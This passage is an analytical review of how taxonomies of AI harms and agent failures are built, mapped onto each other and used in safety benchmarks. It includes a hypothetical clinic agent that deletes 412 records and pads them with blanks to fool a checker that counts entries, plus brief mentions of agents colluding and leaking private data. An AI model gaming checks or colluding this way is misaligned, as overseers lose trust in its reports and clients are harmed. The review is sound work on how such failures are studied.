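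AutoTraceGT has no seed categories, but its instructions contain worked examples, several of them about repeating an approach that has failed. Its core category for GAIA was "persistent repetition without adaptation". Lu and colleagues tested differently worded instructions on ALFWorld, including a version with different examples. The resulting codebooks were about as similar as those from runs that differed only in the order of the traces. This makes it less likely that the examples determined the core category, although the test covered only one benchmark and one model.

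### Several models, or one model several times

Using five models can amount to using one if they all detect the same things. AdaMAST (Cemri et al.) offers a test of this by comparing a panel of four different models with a panel of four copies of GPT-5.4. Both panels labelled 117 traces that four human experts had already labelled. The table shows each panel's agreement (κ) with the experts on broad areas of failure, by how many panel members had to report a failure before it counted.

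| Votes needed | Four different models | Four copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.682 | 0.625 |
| Two | 0.500 | 0.630 |
| Three | 0.307 | 0.563 |

Raising the requirement hardly affects the copies, presumably because they mostly report the same failures. With different models, it removes many failures that the experts recorded but only some of the models noticed. Different models therefore add diversity, but a majority rule discards much of it, as it did with the nurse's category. The first row is weaker evidence that a diverse panel is better overall, because the uncertainty ranges of its two figures overlap.

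The DEFT totals show the same pattern. In the first group of records, the five coders' separate lists contained 73 concepts in total after the first round of merging and deleting, and the longest list had 21. Pooling the lists and merging again left 39. The pooled list would have had about 21 concepts if the other coders had only repeated the longest list, and 73 if no concepts had overlapped or been too rare. In the second group, lists of at most 17 concepts pooled to 29. The models repeated each other a good deal, but the combined list was nearly twice as long as any single one.

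Repeated runs of AutoTraceGT with the same model, on different traces from the same dataset, gave similar codebooks. Their median similarity was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for codebooks from different datasets or models. This measure compares the average meaning of whole codebooks, so a codebook missing one rare category would still score very high. Lu and colleagues used four OpenAI models for most of their experiments. When they tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the programming traces, its codebooks had a median of 11 categories, while the main GPT-5-mini codebook for the same dataset had 20. They say their results do not rule out blind spots shared by all leading models, and they recommend treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

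Coding traces with different methods may add more than repeating the same method. Lu and colleagues predicted whether an agent would fail from the first half of its trace, using either AutoTraceGT's codebooks or codebooks that a model had written from a few example traces. Neither kind of codebook was always better, but using both gave the best predictions in nine of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each kind of codebook must have included some useful behaviours that the other lacked.

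Models can agree with each other much more than they agree with people. After the AdaMAST panel discussed its labels, pairs of models agreed on the exact category with a κ of 0.59 to 0.79, but the panel's agreement with the human experts on the exact category was only about 0.34. Some of that gap comes from translating AdaMAST's codes into the experts' categories. But a team that measured only agreement between models would have concluded that the labelling was fairly reliable.

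### Applying a finished list

The model that labelled 1,642 traces for MAST agreed with the human experts at κ = 0.58 without labelled examples and 0.77 with them. Examples probably help because they show how to label borderline cases that the definitions leave open. Another team could therefore get different counts from the same 14 definitions by choosing different examples.

A κ of 0.77 is close to what the MAST team's annotators reached on unfamiliar systems, but it measures agreement across all modes. For a rare mode, false alarms can still outnumber real cases, as they can with human coders. Labelling more traces would not help if the model kept making the same mistake. A person would need to check a sample of the flagged traces for each rare mode, which takes little time because few traces are flagged.

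The wording of the prompt also affects a model's answer. Cemri and colleagues gave two models an AdaMAST list of codes and asked them to predict whether an agent had solved a maths problem. When the models had to go through the list code by code and quote evidence before answering, their accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points. They found real flaws and then predicted failure even for runs that had succeeded. In another test on computer tasks, successful runs had a median of three codes and failed runs had four. Counting codes only in failed runs would therefore include many problems that are nearly as common in successful ones.

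Models also pick out the incidents in the OECD's monitor. If a model wrongly rejects an event, people who later check the labels on accepted incidents will never see it.

### New failures and old categories

Suppose a later version of the clinic's agent works out that the checking agent looks only at the number of entries. It deletes 412 records and adds blank ones to restore the total. MAST has no mode for an agent that deceives its checker, and a model applying the list would probably choose "incorrect verification", since the checker approved bad work. The developer would see a small rise in a familiar category and might improve the checker without learning that the clinic's agent had started deceiving it.

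In this example, the model read the trace correctly and picked the closest answer to the question it was asked. ErrorMap instructs the model to assign the "single most relevant category" to each error and to use "Other" only if nothing fits well. Broad categories such as "logical reasoning error" fit almost anything to some degree, so "Other" stays nearly empty. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report one "Other" case among 7,049 in their text, but 0.8% in a table. They present the low number as evidence that the list covers nearly all errors, but a model that stretches the categories would produce the same result.

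ErrorMap's comparison with human coders gives some reason for concern. The MMLU-Pro team had analysed GPT-4o's errors on its benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions by hand and put 10% under "other". ErrorMap produced a broadly similar distribution for the same benchmark and model, but with no "other" category. It may have correctly classified errors that the human coders could not, or it may have forced them into categories where they did not belong. Reading those cases, rather than comparing percentages, would show which it did.

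Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report that their labels were 92% accurate. In that test, a second model decided whether an error better fitted its assigned category or another chosen at random. Guessing would score 50%, and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. For the clinic's agent, the second model would easily choose "incorrect verification" over "conversation reset", even though neither describes what happened.

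A team could ask the model to describe each failure in its own words before showing it the list of categories. The model might then write "adds blank records to pass the check", and a person could look for descriptions that fit their assigned category poorly. A team can also test directly whether the model forces failures into the listed categories by removing a known category, such as step repetition, and running the model again on traces that contain it. If the model answers "none of these" for most of those traces, it would probably do the same for some new failures. If it spreads them over the remaining categories, a low count under "other" is very weak evidence that the list is complete.

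## Published taxonomies compared by how they were built

Two taxonomies can look alike even though their makers read different material and followed different rules, so the table below compares how seven published taxonomies were built, step by step.

The disability review started from the taxonomy in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), which sorts the harms that computing researchers describe into five themes. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from a project led from MIT, collects other people's taxonomies and classifies the risks in them. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents the list of hazards that MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, needed for testing chatbots. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase,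 2023) describes the taxonomy that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made for the AI Incident Database (AIID). *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, from the 2025 AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES), classifies 499 incidents. Volunteers wrote AIAAIC's list after an open call, and annotators built MAST from agent traces.

| Taxonomy | Source material | Coders | Starting categories | Merging rule | Retention rule | Agreement figure | Labels per case | Residual category | How it is revised |
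|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical harms (Shelby) | 172 papers and frameworks | Two researchers extracted harms; the authors grouped them | None fixed | Merge synonyms; the most-cited term becomes the heading | Keep the number of main headings manageable | Not reported | Several | None | Not reported after publication |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 74 taxonomies and frameworks | The research team | The best-fitting existing scheme | Use an existing category if the risk fits | Add or change categories for risks that do not fit | None in the summary | One domain per risk | "Other" for causes, none for domains | New taxonomies added periodically |
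| MLCommons hazards, v0.5 | Taxonomies, datasets, papers, industry guidelines, 12 interviews | A few authors, with comments from a working group | New list, after a review of existing ones | Not reported; written rules settle overlaps | Widely recognised crime, or heightened societal or personal risk | None given for the taxonomy | One | None | Numbered versions |
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | About 100 AIID incidents | CSET annotators | CSET's 2021 taxonomy | Weigh detail against grouping similar harms | For intangible harms: frequent, of policy interest, easy to assess | Described only as lower for intangible harms | Several | "Other" in the general framework | New editions; users can adapt it |
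| AIES study | 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC | Two of the authors | Two earlier harm taxonomies combined | Not reported | Applied to at least one incident | Not reported | Up to two harms | None | Not reported |
| AIAAIC | Earlier taxonomies, a user survey, 39 test incidents | More than 25 volunteers | Drawn from earlier taxonomies | Rough consensus | Rough consensus | Alpha for each incident | Any number | None among the nine broad types | Definitions revised after test rounds |
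| MAST | About 150 traces | Six annotators | None fixed | Merge and split until annotators apply the list consistently | No minimum reported | κ = 0.88 | Several | None | New versions of the paper |

Of the seven taxonomies in the table, only MAST has a single overall agreement figure, but that doesn't make it the most reliable. Shelby and colleagues followed Braun and Clarke's reflexive approach, which does not use agreement as a test, and the two coders in the AIES study discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus.

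### Building a list from other people's lists

Shelby and colleagues searched a database of computing literature, followed citations and looked for reports by non-profit organisations. Two researchers independently recorded how each source defined harm and added a code whenever they found a new type of harm. The team merged codes such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", then grouped the rest. A term became its group's heading if it could cover the other terms and authors cited it most often.

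This rule favours established vocabulary. Shelby and colleagues found strong agreement in the literature on the terms for three of the five themes: representational harms (a system reinforces demeaning or false beliefs about a group), allocative harms (it denies people resources such as loans or jobs) and quality-of-service harms (it works worse for some people). But "representational harm" and "allocative harm" were among their eight search terms, so the search was likely to find papers that used them. The agreement on quality of service is better evidence, because that phrase was not a search term.

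The team formed the other two themes, interpersonal harms and harms to society, by grouping what remained, and these themes cover much more varied material. "Physical harms" is one entry under "diminished health/well-being", a subtype of interpersonal harm, whereas CSET makes physical health and safety a main category. Someone who reads only Shelby and colleagues' five headings could easily miss that their taxonomy covers deaths caused by self-driving cars.

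Shelby and colleagues chose the number of headings to suit practitioners who know little about harms. They also showed drafts to product managers, engineers, policy researchers, ethicists and social scientists found through their own networks. This probably made the list easier to use at a technology company. They acknowledge that the list reflects academic work more than community advocacy, and that the literature is mostly Eurocentric. Their search ended in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT.

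Slattery and colleagues instead used best-fit framework synthesis. They chose the existing classification that best suited their purpose and tried to place every risk in it. When a risk did not fit, they changed a category, added one or reorganised the scheme, and repeated this until the scheme covered the risks in their database. They produced two taxonomies because some sources classify causes while others classify hazards and harms. "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", for example, does not belong on the same list as "noisy training data". One taxonomy records who or what causes a risk, whether intentionally, and when. The other has seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains.

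Starting from an existing scheme saves work and makes the result easier to compare with earlier research. But coders extend the scheme only when they notice that a risk does not fit, and a poor fit is easy to miss when the categories are broad. The procedure protects rare categories, because a single risk that fits nowhere can justify a change. "AI welfare and rights" contains less than 1% of the risks and appears in 3% of the source documents, so even a low frequency threshold could have removed it.

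The repository's percentages depend on how finely its sources divide their subjects:

| Subdomain | Share of all risks | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
| Environmental harm | 4% | 38% |
| False or misleading information | 3% | 37% |

Toxic content ranks above discrimination by number of risks, but nearly twice as many documents mention discrimination. This is probably because some documents list hate speech, violence, pornography and similar content separately, and each entry counts as a risk. The last column is more useful to a policymaker who wants to know how widely authors share a concern. Neither column measures how often the harm happens.

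The two taxonomies also differ in how they handle risks that don't fit their categories. The taxonomy of causes has an "other" option. For intent, 31% of risks are coded this way because many sources do not specify whether the harm is deliberate or accidental, and Slattery and colleagues coded risks as the original authors presented them, without guessing. The taxonomy of domains has no "other" option, although some risks are assigned a domain but no subdomain.

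The repository grew from 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies in the 2025 version of the paper to 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies in Slattery (2026), *The AI risk repository*. The 74 taxonomies are not independent, because taxonomists borrow from each other. The AIES study used the repository's taxonomy of causes to look for possible failure modes, and took most of its harm categories from AIAAIC and from a taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. The repository team then added the AIES study in December 2025, according to MIT's *Repository Update* (2025). A category that several authors copied from one source can therefore appear in the repository several times and look like a widely shared finding.

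### Writing a list for a test

MLCommons needed categories that would work in a benchmark. Over ten weeks, a small group of authors reviewed more than 25 taxonomies, more than 50 safety datasets and a similar number of papers, along with technology companies' content moderation rules. They interviewed 12 experts from civil society and took comments at the weekly meetings of a large working group.

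Vidgen and colleagues also refined the definitions by writing and reviewing test prompts, which can quickly expose unclear boundaries. If one person writes a prompt about sexual violence for "violent crimes" and another writes the same prompt for "sex-related crimes", the team needs a rule. They assign such prompts to sex-related crimes, or to child sexual exploitation if the victim is under 18, and they assign violence against oneself to suicide and self-harm. These rules let each prompt count once but hide overlaps, so the team was considering allowing several labels per prompt in future versions.

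Their retention rule could admit a hazard, however rare, if the resulting harm is widely recognised as a crime, or if it poses a heightened risk to society or to individuals. Chemical and biological weapons therefore have a category even though a database of news incidents might contain very few cases. The criminal-law criterion also narrows what the categories cover. The category for non-violent crimes excludes acts that usually lead only to civil penalties, such as breach of contract. The category for violent crimes excludes purely emotional abuse, which no other category in version 0.5 specifically addresses.

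Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark had 13 categories, seven of them with tests. *AILuminate*, the paper on version 1.0, lists 12, as does MLCommons's own description of the benchmark. Version 1.0 moves elections from their own category to "specialized advice", alongside financial, health and legal advice. Vidgen and colleagues had given election misinformation as an example of a heightened risk to society, whereas bad financial or medical advice mainly hurts the person who follows it. The merger combines problems originally listed for different reasons, though it may make sense for writing prompts.

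### Harms that observers can verify

CSET developed its taxonomy from a year of annotating about 100 incidents. Hoffmann and Frase separate *tangible* harm, which an observer can verify, from *intangible* harm, which nobody can observe directly. A broken arm is tangible, while a child's distress at a violent video is intangible, even if the child is visibly crying.

The distinction between tangible and intangible harms came partly from disagreements between annotators. They disagreed about intangible harms more often than about tangible ones, and they identified deaths most consistently. In one incident, a Scottish football club used an AI camera that kept following a referee's bald head and missed the match. Some people would see only an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Separating the two kinds of harm lets researchers analyse the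 clearer cases without first settling the harder ones.

CSET's version for the AIID also records how close a tangible harm came to happening. If a self-driving car runs a red light and injures a pedestrian, it is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If nobody is nearby, it is still a potential harm, because the same fault could injure someone later. CSET does not make these distinctions for intangible harms, since news reports seldom contain enough detail.

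The AIES study takes nearly the opposite approach to uncertainty. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, its coders assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered significant harm. This avoids losing serious cases for lack of information, but the resulting counts mix confirmed harms with possible ones. CSET keeps the two separate for tangible harms.

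CSET's version for the AIID has only three specific intangible harms: detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that psychological harm and privacy violations are also relevant. They chose these three because they occurred relatively often, interested policymakers and AI researchers, and were fairly easy to assess. Selecting for ease of assessment favours harms that annotators can recognise consistently, much as setting a target for agreement between annotators does.

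### What MIT's tracker added

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses 13 categories of harm, ten of them based on CSET's taxonomy. The other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or their ability to find out what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model reads the reports on each AIID incident and rates the severity of every type of harm on a five-level scale.

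Under CSET's categories for the AIID, a researcher could not count these three harms separately. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusions and the user becomes terrified but is not physically hurt. An annotator could record the chatbot's output as detrimental content but had no category for the user's terror. Detrimental content also covered misinformation, so annotators could not use it to distinguish a false claim that nobody believed from one that left a town unsure whether its water was safe.

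CSET's annotators did record whether an incident involved a minor, so a researcher could find cases of detrimental content involving children. But that group could include both a sexual deepfake of a pupil and a violent video that YouTube showed to a child, and separating them would require rereading the reports. This was a large gap, since sexualization and sexual exploitation made up a third of cases in the study of child-related incidents described earlier.

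Adding a category takes less work with the tracker than with human annotators, because the model can apply it to old incidents as well as new ones. A new category can also raise the total number of recorded harms, because one incident can count under several categories. The lowest rating, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so it doesn't necessarily indicate a minor harm.

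MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but gives no figure. Agreement could still be low for psychological harm, since CSET's annotators had particular trouble with intangible harms. Because the tracker rates incidents one at a time, it also does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses, and adding categories would not fix this.

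### When the starting list is too narrow

The AIES study began with broader lists of harms than CSET's and reported only one new harm, "overburdening ecosystems," which applied to 26 incidents. It covers cases such as magazines that closed submissions because AI-generated stories had overwhelmed their editors. Earlier taxonomies had included the long-term loss of human creativity, but not the immediate burden on people who have to sort through AI-generated material.

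Its list of failure modes needed much more revision. The list started from a taxonomy of engineering failures by Raji and colleagues, but many of the 499 incidents involved people misusing systems that worked. The coders added failure modes for use, which became the largest group with a count of 301, including 198 for malicious use. Development and evaluation had a count of 118, design 112 and release nine. If the coders had kept the original list, they would have had to force the misuse cases into engineering categories or leave them out.

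A single incident was enough to keep a category in the final list, as with job loss and addiction. But the coders recorded at most two harms per incident, choosing the most severe, so the results could undercount a less severe harm that usually occurs alongside worse ones.

Two taxonomies can also use the same heading for different things. Of the 69 "psychological" harms in the AIES study, 46 are sexualization, mostly fake pornography of people who had not used the system, and only five are emotional distress. In MIT's tracker, much of the comparable material involving children could go under child sexual exploitation and abuse. Comparing the two totals for psychological harm would therefore show little about whether the problem had grown.

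### One case in seven taxonomies

The fake nude images of schoolgirls in Almendralejo would probably end up in quite different places:

| Taxonomy | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Sociotechnical harms | Technology-facilitated violence, under interpersonal harms |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, or exposure to toxic content |
| MLCommons | Child sexual exploitation |
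| CSET's version for the AIID | Detrimental content |
| AIES study | Sexualization, under psychological harms |
| AIAAIC | Objectification, loss of dignity or harassment |
| MAST | None |

The repository's first option applies because its definition includes "creating humiliating or sexual imagery" to gain an advantage over someone. That category describes what the perpetrator did, the AIES study's describes what happened to the victim, and Shelby and colleagues' label describes the relationship between them. MLCommons would treat the case as a crime that a chatbot must not assist. All four descriptions are reasonable, but a count of "malicious use" in one taxonomy and a count of "psychological harm" in another may include the same incidents.

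MAST has no category for the Almendralejo case because it describes how teams of agents fail at their tasks, and the app did what its users wanted.

### Mapping other taxonomies onto MAST

Researchers often compare two taxonomies by matching their categories, but checking individual failures can give a different result. Li and colleagues found no MAST counterpart for the types that cover 63% of their GitHub records. When they checked a sample of 50 failures individually, they judged that 78% had no place in MAST.

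Their published counts are enough to reconstruct where the two methods disagreed on those 50.

| | Failure judged to have no place in MAST | Failure judged to fit MAST |
|---|---|---|
| Its type has no MAST counterpart | 29 | 4 |
| Its type has a MAST counterpart | 10 | 7 |

Seventeen failures belonged to types judged to have a MAST counterpart, but ten of them did not fit MAST when checked individually. A type can overlap with a MAST mode without every failure of that type fitting the mode. The two methods agreed 72% of the time, but they would agree about 59% of the time by chance, so κ is only about 0.32. The 63% figure is therefore a rough estimate, and the check suggests it may be too low.

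In the other direction, Li and colleagues matched every MAST mode to at least one of their types. MAST is still not redundant, because several of its finer coordination modes can match the same broader type. A mapping that records only whether each mode has a counterpart does not show this loss of detail.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. Each agent has documents and permissions that the others cannot see. The team studied more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, used automatic tagging and open coding to identify 20 failure modes, and checked important labels against logs of the agents' actions.

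Shekkizhar and colleagues then gave each mode one of four relations to MAST. The counts below come from their mapping.

| Relation to MAST | Modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared: occurs in both settings | 5 | An agent finishes before another has replied |
| Sharper: a more acute form of a MAST mode | 6 | An agent never contacts a colleague who holds material it needs |
| Reframed: the MAST mode changes meaning | 2 | An agent reveals its client's private information |
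| Native: no MAST counterpart | 7 | Buyers' agents secretly agree not to compete |

The share of modes that count as new is 35% if only the native modes are included, 45% if the reframed ones are added, and 75% if the sharper ones are added too. These are shares of categories, so they are not comparable with Li and colleagues' 63%, which is a share of recorded failures.

### Why a mapping is a coding judgement

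Someone mapping one taxonomy onto another has to decide whether two definitions mean the same thing, just as a coder has to decide whether two failures are of the same kind. Shekkizhar and colleagues match "revealing private information" to MAST's "withholding information". The acts are opposites, but both concern what an agent should tell another agent. A stricter mapper could say that MAST has no counterpart to "revealing private information". A more generous one could match secret agreements between buyers' agents to "disobeying the role specification", since those agents may be breaking the rules of the market.

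Their treatment of repetition is harder to defend. They say that step repetition, MAST's most common mode, requires a shared process and does not arise when each agent has its own context. But their mode "delegation without integration" includes agents that repeatedly ask the same agents for material after being told it is unavailable, sometimes in endless loops across the whole team. They match this mode to "ignoring another agent's input", though many coders would also call it step repetition.

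They name three MAST modes with no counterpart in their list: step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset. Two others, task derailment and not recognizing task completion, are also missing from the mapping. These five account for 40.5% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded. The new taxonomy therefore appears to lack counterparts for a large share of MAST's failures, just as MAST lacks counterparts for many of the new modes. The endless loops suggest that some of this gap comes from how the modes were matched and not from real differences between the systems.

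Shekkizhar and colleagues call their mapping "many-to-one and approximate", and Li and colleagues say that theirs does not show which taxonomy is better. Both cautions are sensible because each group mapped its own taxonomy. The researchers know their own definitions and the cases behind them thoroughly, but they may know MAST mainly from its published descriptions. They also have a reason to notice differences, since a new taxonomy needs to add something. AIAAIC's comparison had a related problem, because AIAAIC judged eight other taxonomies by its own nine headings.

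Taxonomy developers can also have an incentive to emphasize similarity. Vidgen and colleagues compared their list with 17 others and concluded that it contains similar categories. MLCommons wanted to encourage a common standard, so similarity was an advantage. Their conclusion may well be right, but researchers proposing a standard could describe the same overlap quite differently from researchers presenting a new taxonomy.

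### Differences that come from scope

Some gaps would remain even with perfect coding, because the teams set out to classify different things. Li and colleagues include failures in outside services, computing infrastructure and user input. Of their 1,196 GitHub records, 568 (47.5%) have a cause outside the agent, and MAST was not designed to describe such causes. If none of these records has a MAST counterpart, they account for about three quarters of the 63% gap.

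The same explanation accounts for less of the gap for research papers. About 67% of those records belong to types without a MAST counterpart, but only 25% have a cause outside the agent, according to labels that a language model helped to assign. So in at least 42% of the records, the failure has no MAST counterpart and the agent was at least partly responsible. Scope probably explains some of these too, since Cemri and colleagues left out common model failures that happen when an agent works alone, but the published totals do not show how many.

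Shekkizhar and colleagues also included only failures that come from the separation between agents and left out general flaws in models. That choice made them more likely to find failure modes with no counterpart in MAST. Their results support the claim that MAST is incomplete for agents with separate clients and private information, but they do not show that MAST's makers overlooked these failures, because the systems studied for MAST had a common goal and no rival clients.

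Checking whether a missing problem appeared in the source material helps separate the effects of scope from those of coding. Environmental harm appears in 38% of the MIT repository's documents but accounts for only two cases in the AIES study. The study has a category for it, so the low count probably reflects the source, as pollution from data centres rarely produces a single newsworthy event. Hoffmann and Frase, by contrast, knew about psychological harm but chose not to give it a category in CSET's taxonomy. MIT later added one for incidents from the same database.

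For many gaps between taxonomies, the published papers do not establish whether the gap is real. Li and colleagues suggest comparing taxonomies on the same labelled cases. The best coders would be people who wrote neither taxonomy. They could apply both codebooks to cases from a new source, with "nothing fits" as an option. If they agreed that a case had no place in MAST, the gap would probably be real. If they split evenly, the problem would be an unclear boundary, and a mapping by either taxonomy's authors would have hidden that disagreement by recording only a yes or no.

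## How categories change what an evaluation measures

A failure taxonomy can affect which of two AI agents a clinic chooses, even though the clinic will probably look at their safety scores without ever reading the taxonomy. Benchmark makers write test items for the taxonomy's categories and often average the results by category. The person or model judging the outputs has to pick from its labels. Developers who want a better score then work on the failures included in the score.

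### What the score is supposed to stand for

Nobody can observe safety directly, so a benchmark measures something else as a sign of it. *Construct validity* is how well a measurement reflects the phenomenon, or construct, it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how it reached AI research. In 2021, Jacobs and Wallach argued that many fairness harms come from a mismatch between a construct and how people measure it. In 2025, Wallach and colleagues distinguished four levels at which such a mismatch can arise.

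For the clinic, the *background concept* is the loose idea of an agent that staff can trust with patient records. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition of that idea, such as a list of failures the agent must avoid. The *measurement instrument* is the set of test items and scoring rules, and the *measurement* is the resulting score. A taxonomy is part of the systematized concept, so a mistake in it carries over into the tests and the score, even if the team writes and scores the tests carefully.

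Suppose a vote removed the nurse's category, "allergy note not carried over", from the clinic's taxonomy. An agent that drops allergy notes could then get a perfect score on an evaluation based on that taxonomy. This is a failure of *content validity*, or whether the tests cover the relevant domain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, points out that a benchmark can give consistent scores while leaving out part of what it is meant to measure.

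An over-broad category causes a different problem. Suppose "data handling" has 90 items about date formats and ten about deleting records (invented figures).

| | Format items failed | Deletion items failed | "Data handling" failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version of the agent | 30 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 31% |
| New version | 9 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 15% |

The failure rate has halved, but the agent now fails six times as many deletion items. The clinic would see an improvement because the category combines two things that can move in opposite directions.

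Weak definitions are common in this field. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks and found patterns in the constructs, tasks and scoring that undermine the conclusions people draw from the benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety in particular is under-specified as a construct.

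### Which test items people write

Categories shape a test most directly when a program generates the test items from them, as with ATBench, the set of agent runs described earlier. The program could not sample a failure mode that wasn't on its list. ATBench's lists of risk sources, failure modes and harms allow 1,120 combinations, some of which make little sense. The benchmark has 497 unsafe runs, so more than half of the combinations have no example.

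A category on the list may also have few tests or none. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorted 40 benchmarks into ten risk categories. No benchmark focused mainly on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rephrases a request, although seven touched on it. The other nine categories each had at least three benchmarks, but some coverage was narrow. Nearly all the tests for "environment and ecosystem risks" involved household robots. The seven benchmarks covering memory mostly planted false or malicious material in what the agent stores or retrieves.

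None of the seven benchmarks tested what happens when an agent shortens its own records to save space and drops a safety instruction. The clinic might tell its agent in the morning to ask before deleting anything, and by the afternoon the agent's summary might no longer contain that instruction. A reader who sees seven benchmarks under "memory" could easily assume somebody has tested for this.

The format of test items also limits what a benchmark can measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed use isolated, single-turn interactions. The child-incident study has categories for compulsive use and over-reliance, but a single question and answer cannot show a habit that develops over months.

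### How much each category counts

Someone has to combine an evaluation's results. Suppose a benchmark measures how often two models break its rules on hate, violence and privacy (all figures are invented, and lower is better).

| | Hate | Violence | Privacy | Mean of three categories | Mean after splitting privacy in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2% | 12% | 5.3% | 7% |
| Model B | 7% | 7% | 3% | 5.7% | 5% |

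With three equally weighted categories (hate, violence and privacy), model A looks slightly safer than model B. The team then splits privacy into "revealing personal data" and "helping to track people", and each model has the same rate in both new categories as it had in the old one. Model B now looks safer, although neither model has changed, because privacy makes up half the score instead of a third. Merging hate and violence would have the same effect if each model's rate in the merged category were the average of its rates in the original two.

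If privacy has weight *w* and hate and violence share the rest equally, the scores are:

Model A: 2(1 − *w*) + 12*w* = 2 + 10*w*

Model B: 7(1 − *w*) + 3*w* = 7 − 4*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 5/14, or about 36%, and above that model B looks safer. If a fifth of a benchmark's items were on privacy and every item counted equally, model A would be well ahead, at 4% against 6.2%. No weight is correct in general. A clinic with thousands of patient records would probably weight privacy heavily, while a company running a public forum might care more about hate.

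Real benchmarks show the same sensitivity, though usually less clearly. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic language models on 8,270 harmful requests, each written in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Its main comparison between varieties averages the rates of unsafe responses in 11 categories, giving each category equal weight. The published percentages imply that intellectual property has about 166 requests, or 2% of the total, but it gets 9% of the weight in the average.

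The model ALLaM averaged 0.9 points higher in Moroccan Arabic than in standard Arabic, but without the intellectual property category it would have averaged about 0.8 points lower. This was the only one of 15 comparisons in which removing a single category reversed the direction, and the original difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The effect was larger for Qwen 3.8, a multilingual model. The unsafe share of its responses across all requests rose from 1.4% in standard Arabic to between 2.5% and 3.6% in the regional varieties. The equal-weight average rose from 1.3% to between 3.4% and 5.9%, largely because the unsafe share for intellectual property rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%.

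The unit of counting can matter as much as the categories. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) examines a guard model, which checks other models' behaviour for danger, on 731 labelled steps from 197 interactions. The harmful interactions averaged about seven steps each and the harmless ones fewer than two, so harmful material made up 72% of the steps but 37% of the interactions. The guard's F1, which combines how many dangers it catches with how many of its alarms are right, was 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction did. F1 was lower by interaction because false alarms counted for more, while the guard's ability to tell harmful from harmless cases was about the same. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on the two kinds of case, barely changed (0.754 by step and 0.776 by interaction).

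Sometimes the weights hardly matter. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of genetic data, has 100 tasks in 13 categories of very different sizes. Weighting tasks equally ranks 40 models in almost the same order as weighting categories equally, with a correlation of 0.988, though models with adjacent ranks can still swap places. Weights matter most when two models have close totals but different strengths, as in the invented example.

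Equal weights also ignore severity. Only two of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed give more weight to worse outcomes. In the others, as they put it, sending an unnecessary notification could count the same as transferring $10,000 to the wrong account.

### Which answers a judge may give

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge responses, and the labels it can assign limit what the results can show. Some of the models that Abdelnasser and colleagues used as judges could label a response only "safe" or "unsafe". Another, Qwen3Guard, could also label it "controversial" if its harmfulness depended on context. The unsafe rate then depends on how the team counts "controversial" responses.

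| Model tested | "Controversial" counted as unsafe | "Controversial" counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Karnak 1 | 19.8% | 9.1% |
| Fanar 2 | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| ALLaM 2 | 4.4% | 1.5% |

Both columns use the same responses and the same judge's labels. The choice of which way to merge the middle label changes every rate by a factor of two or more, but it doesn't change the order of the models.

Longer lists of labels cause other problems. On ATBench, GPT-5.4 was fairly good at recognising when an agent's run was unsafe, but it named the right failure mode in only 13.5% of unsafe runs. In one example, where an agent chose a malicious tool, all four judges noticed the danger but none picked "choosing malicious tool". They chose broader labels instead, such as "unconfirmed or over-privileged action". A developer counting these labels would overcount the broad failure and undercount the specific one.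 The list itself is partly responsible, since human annotators also struggled with its failure modes.

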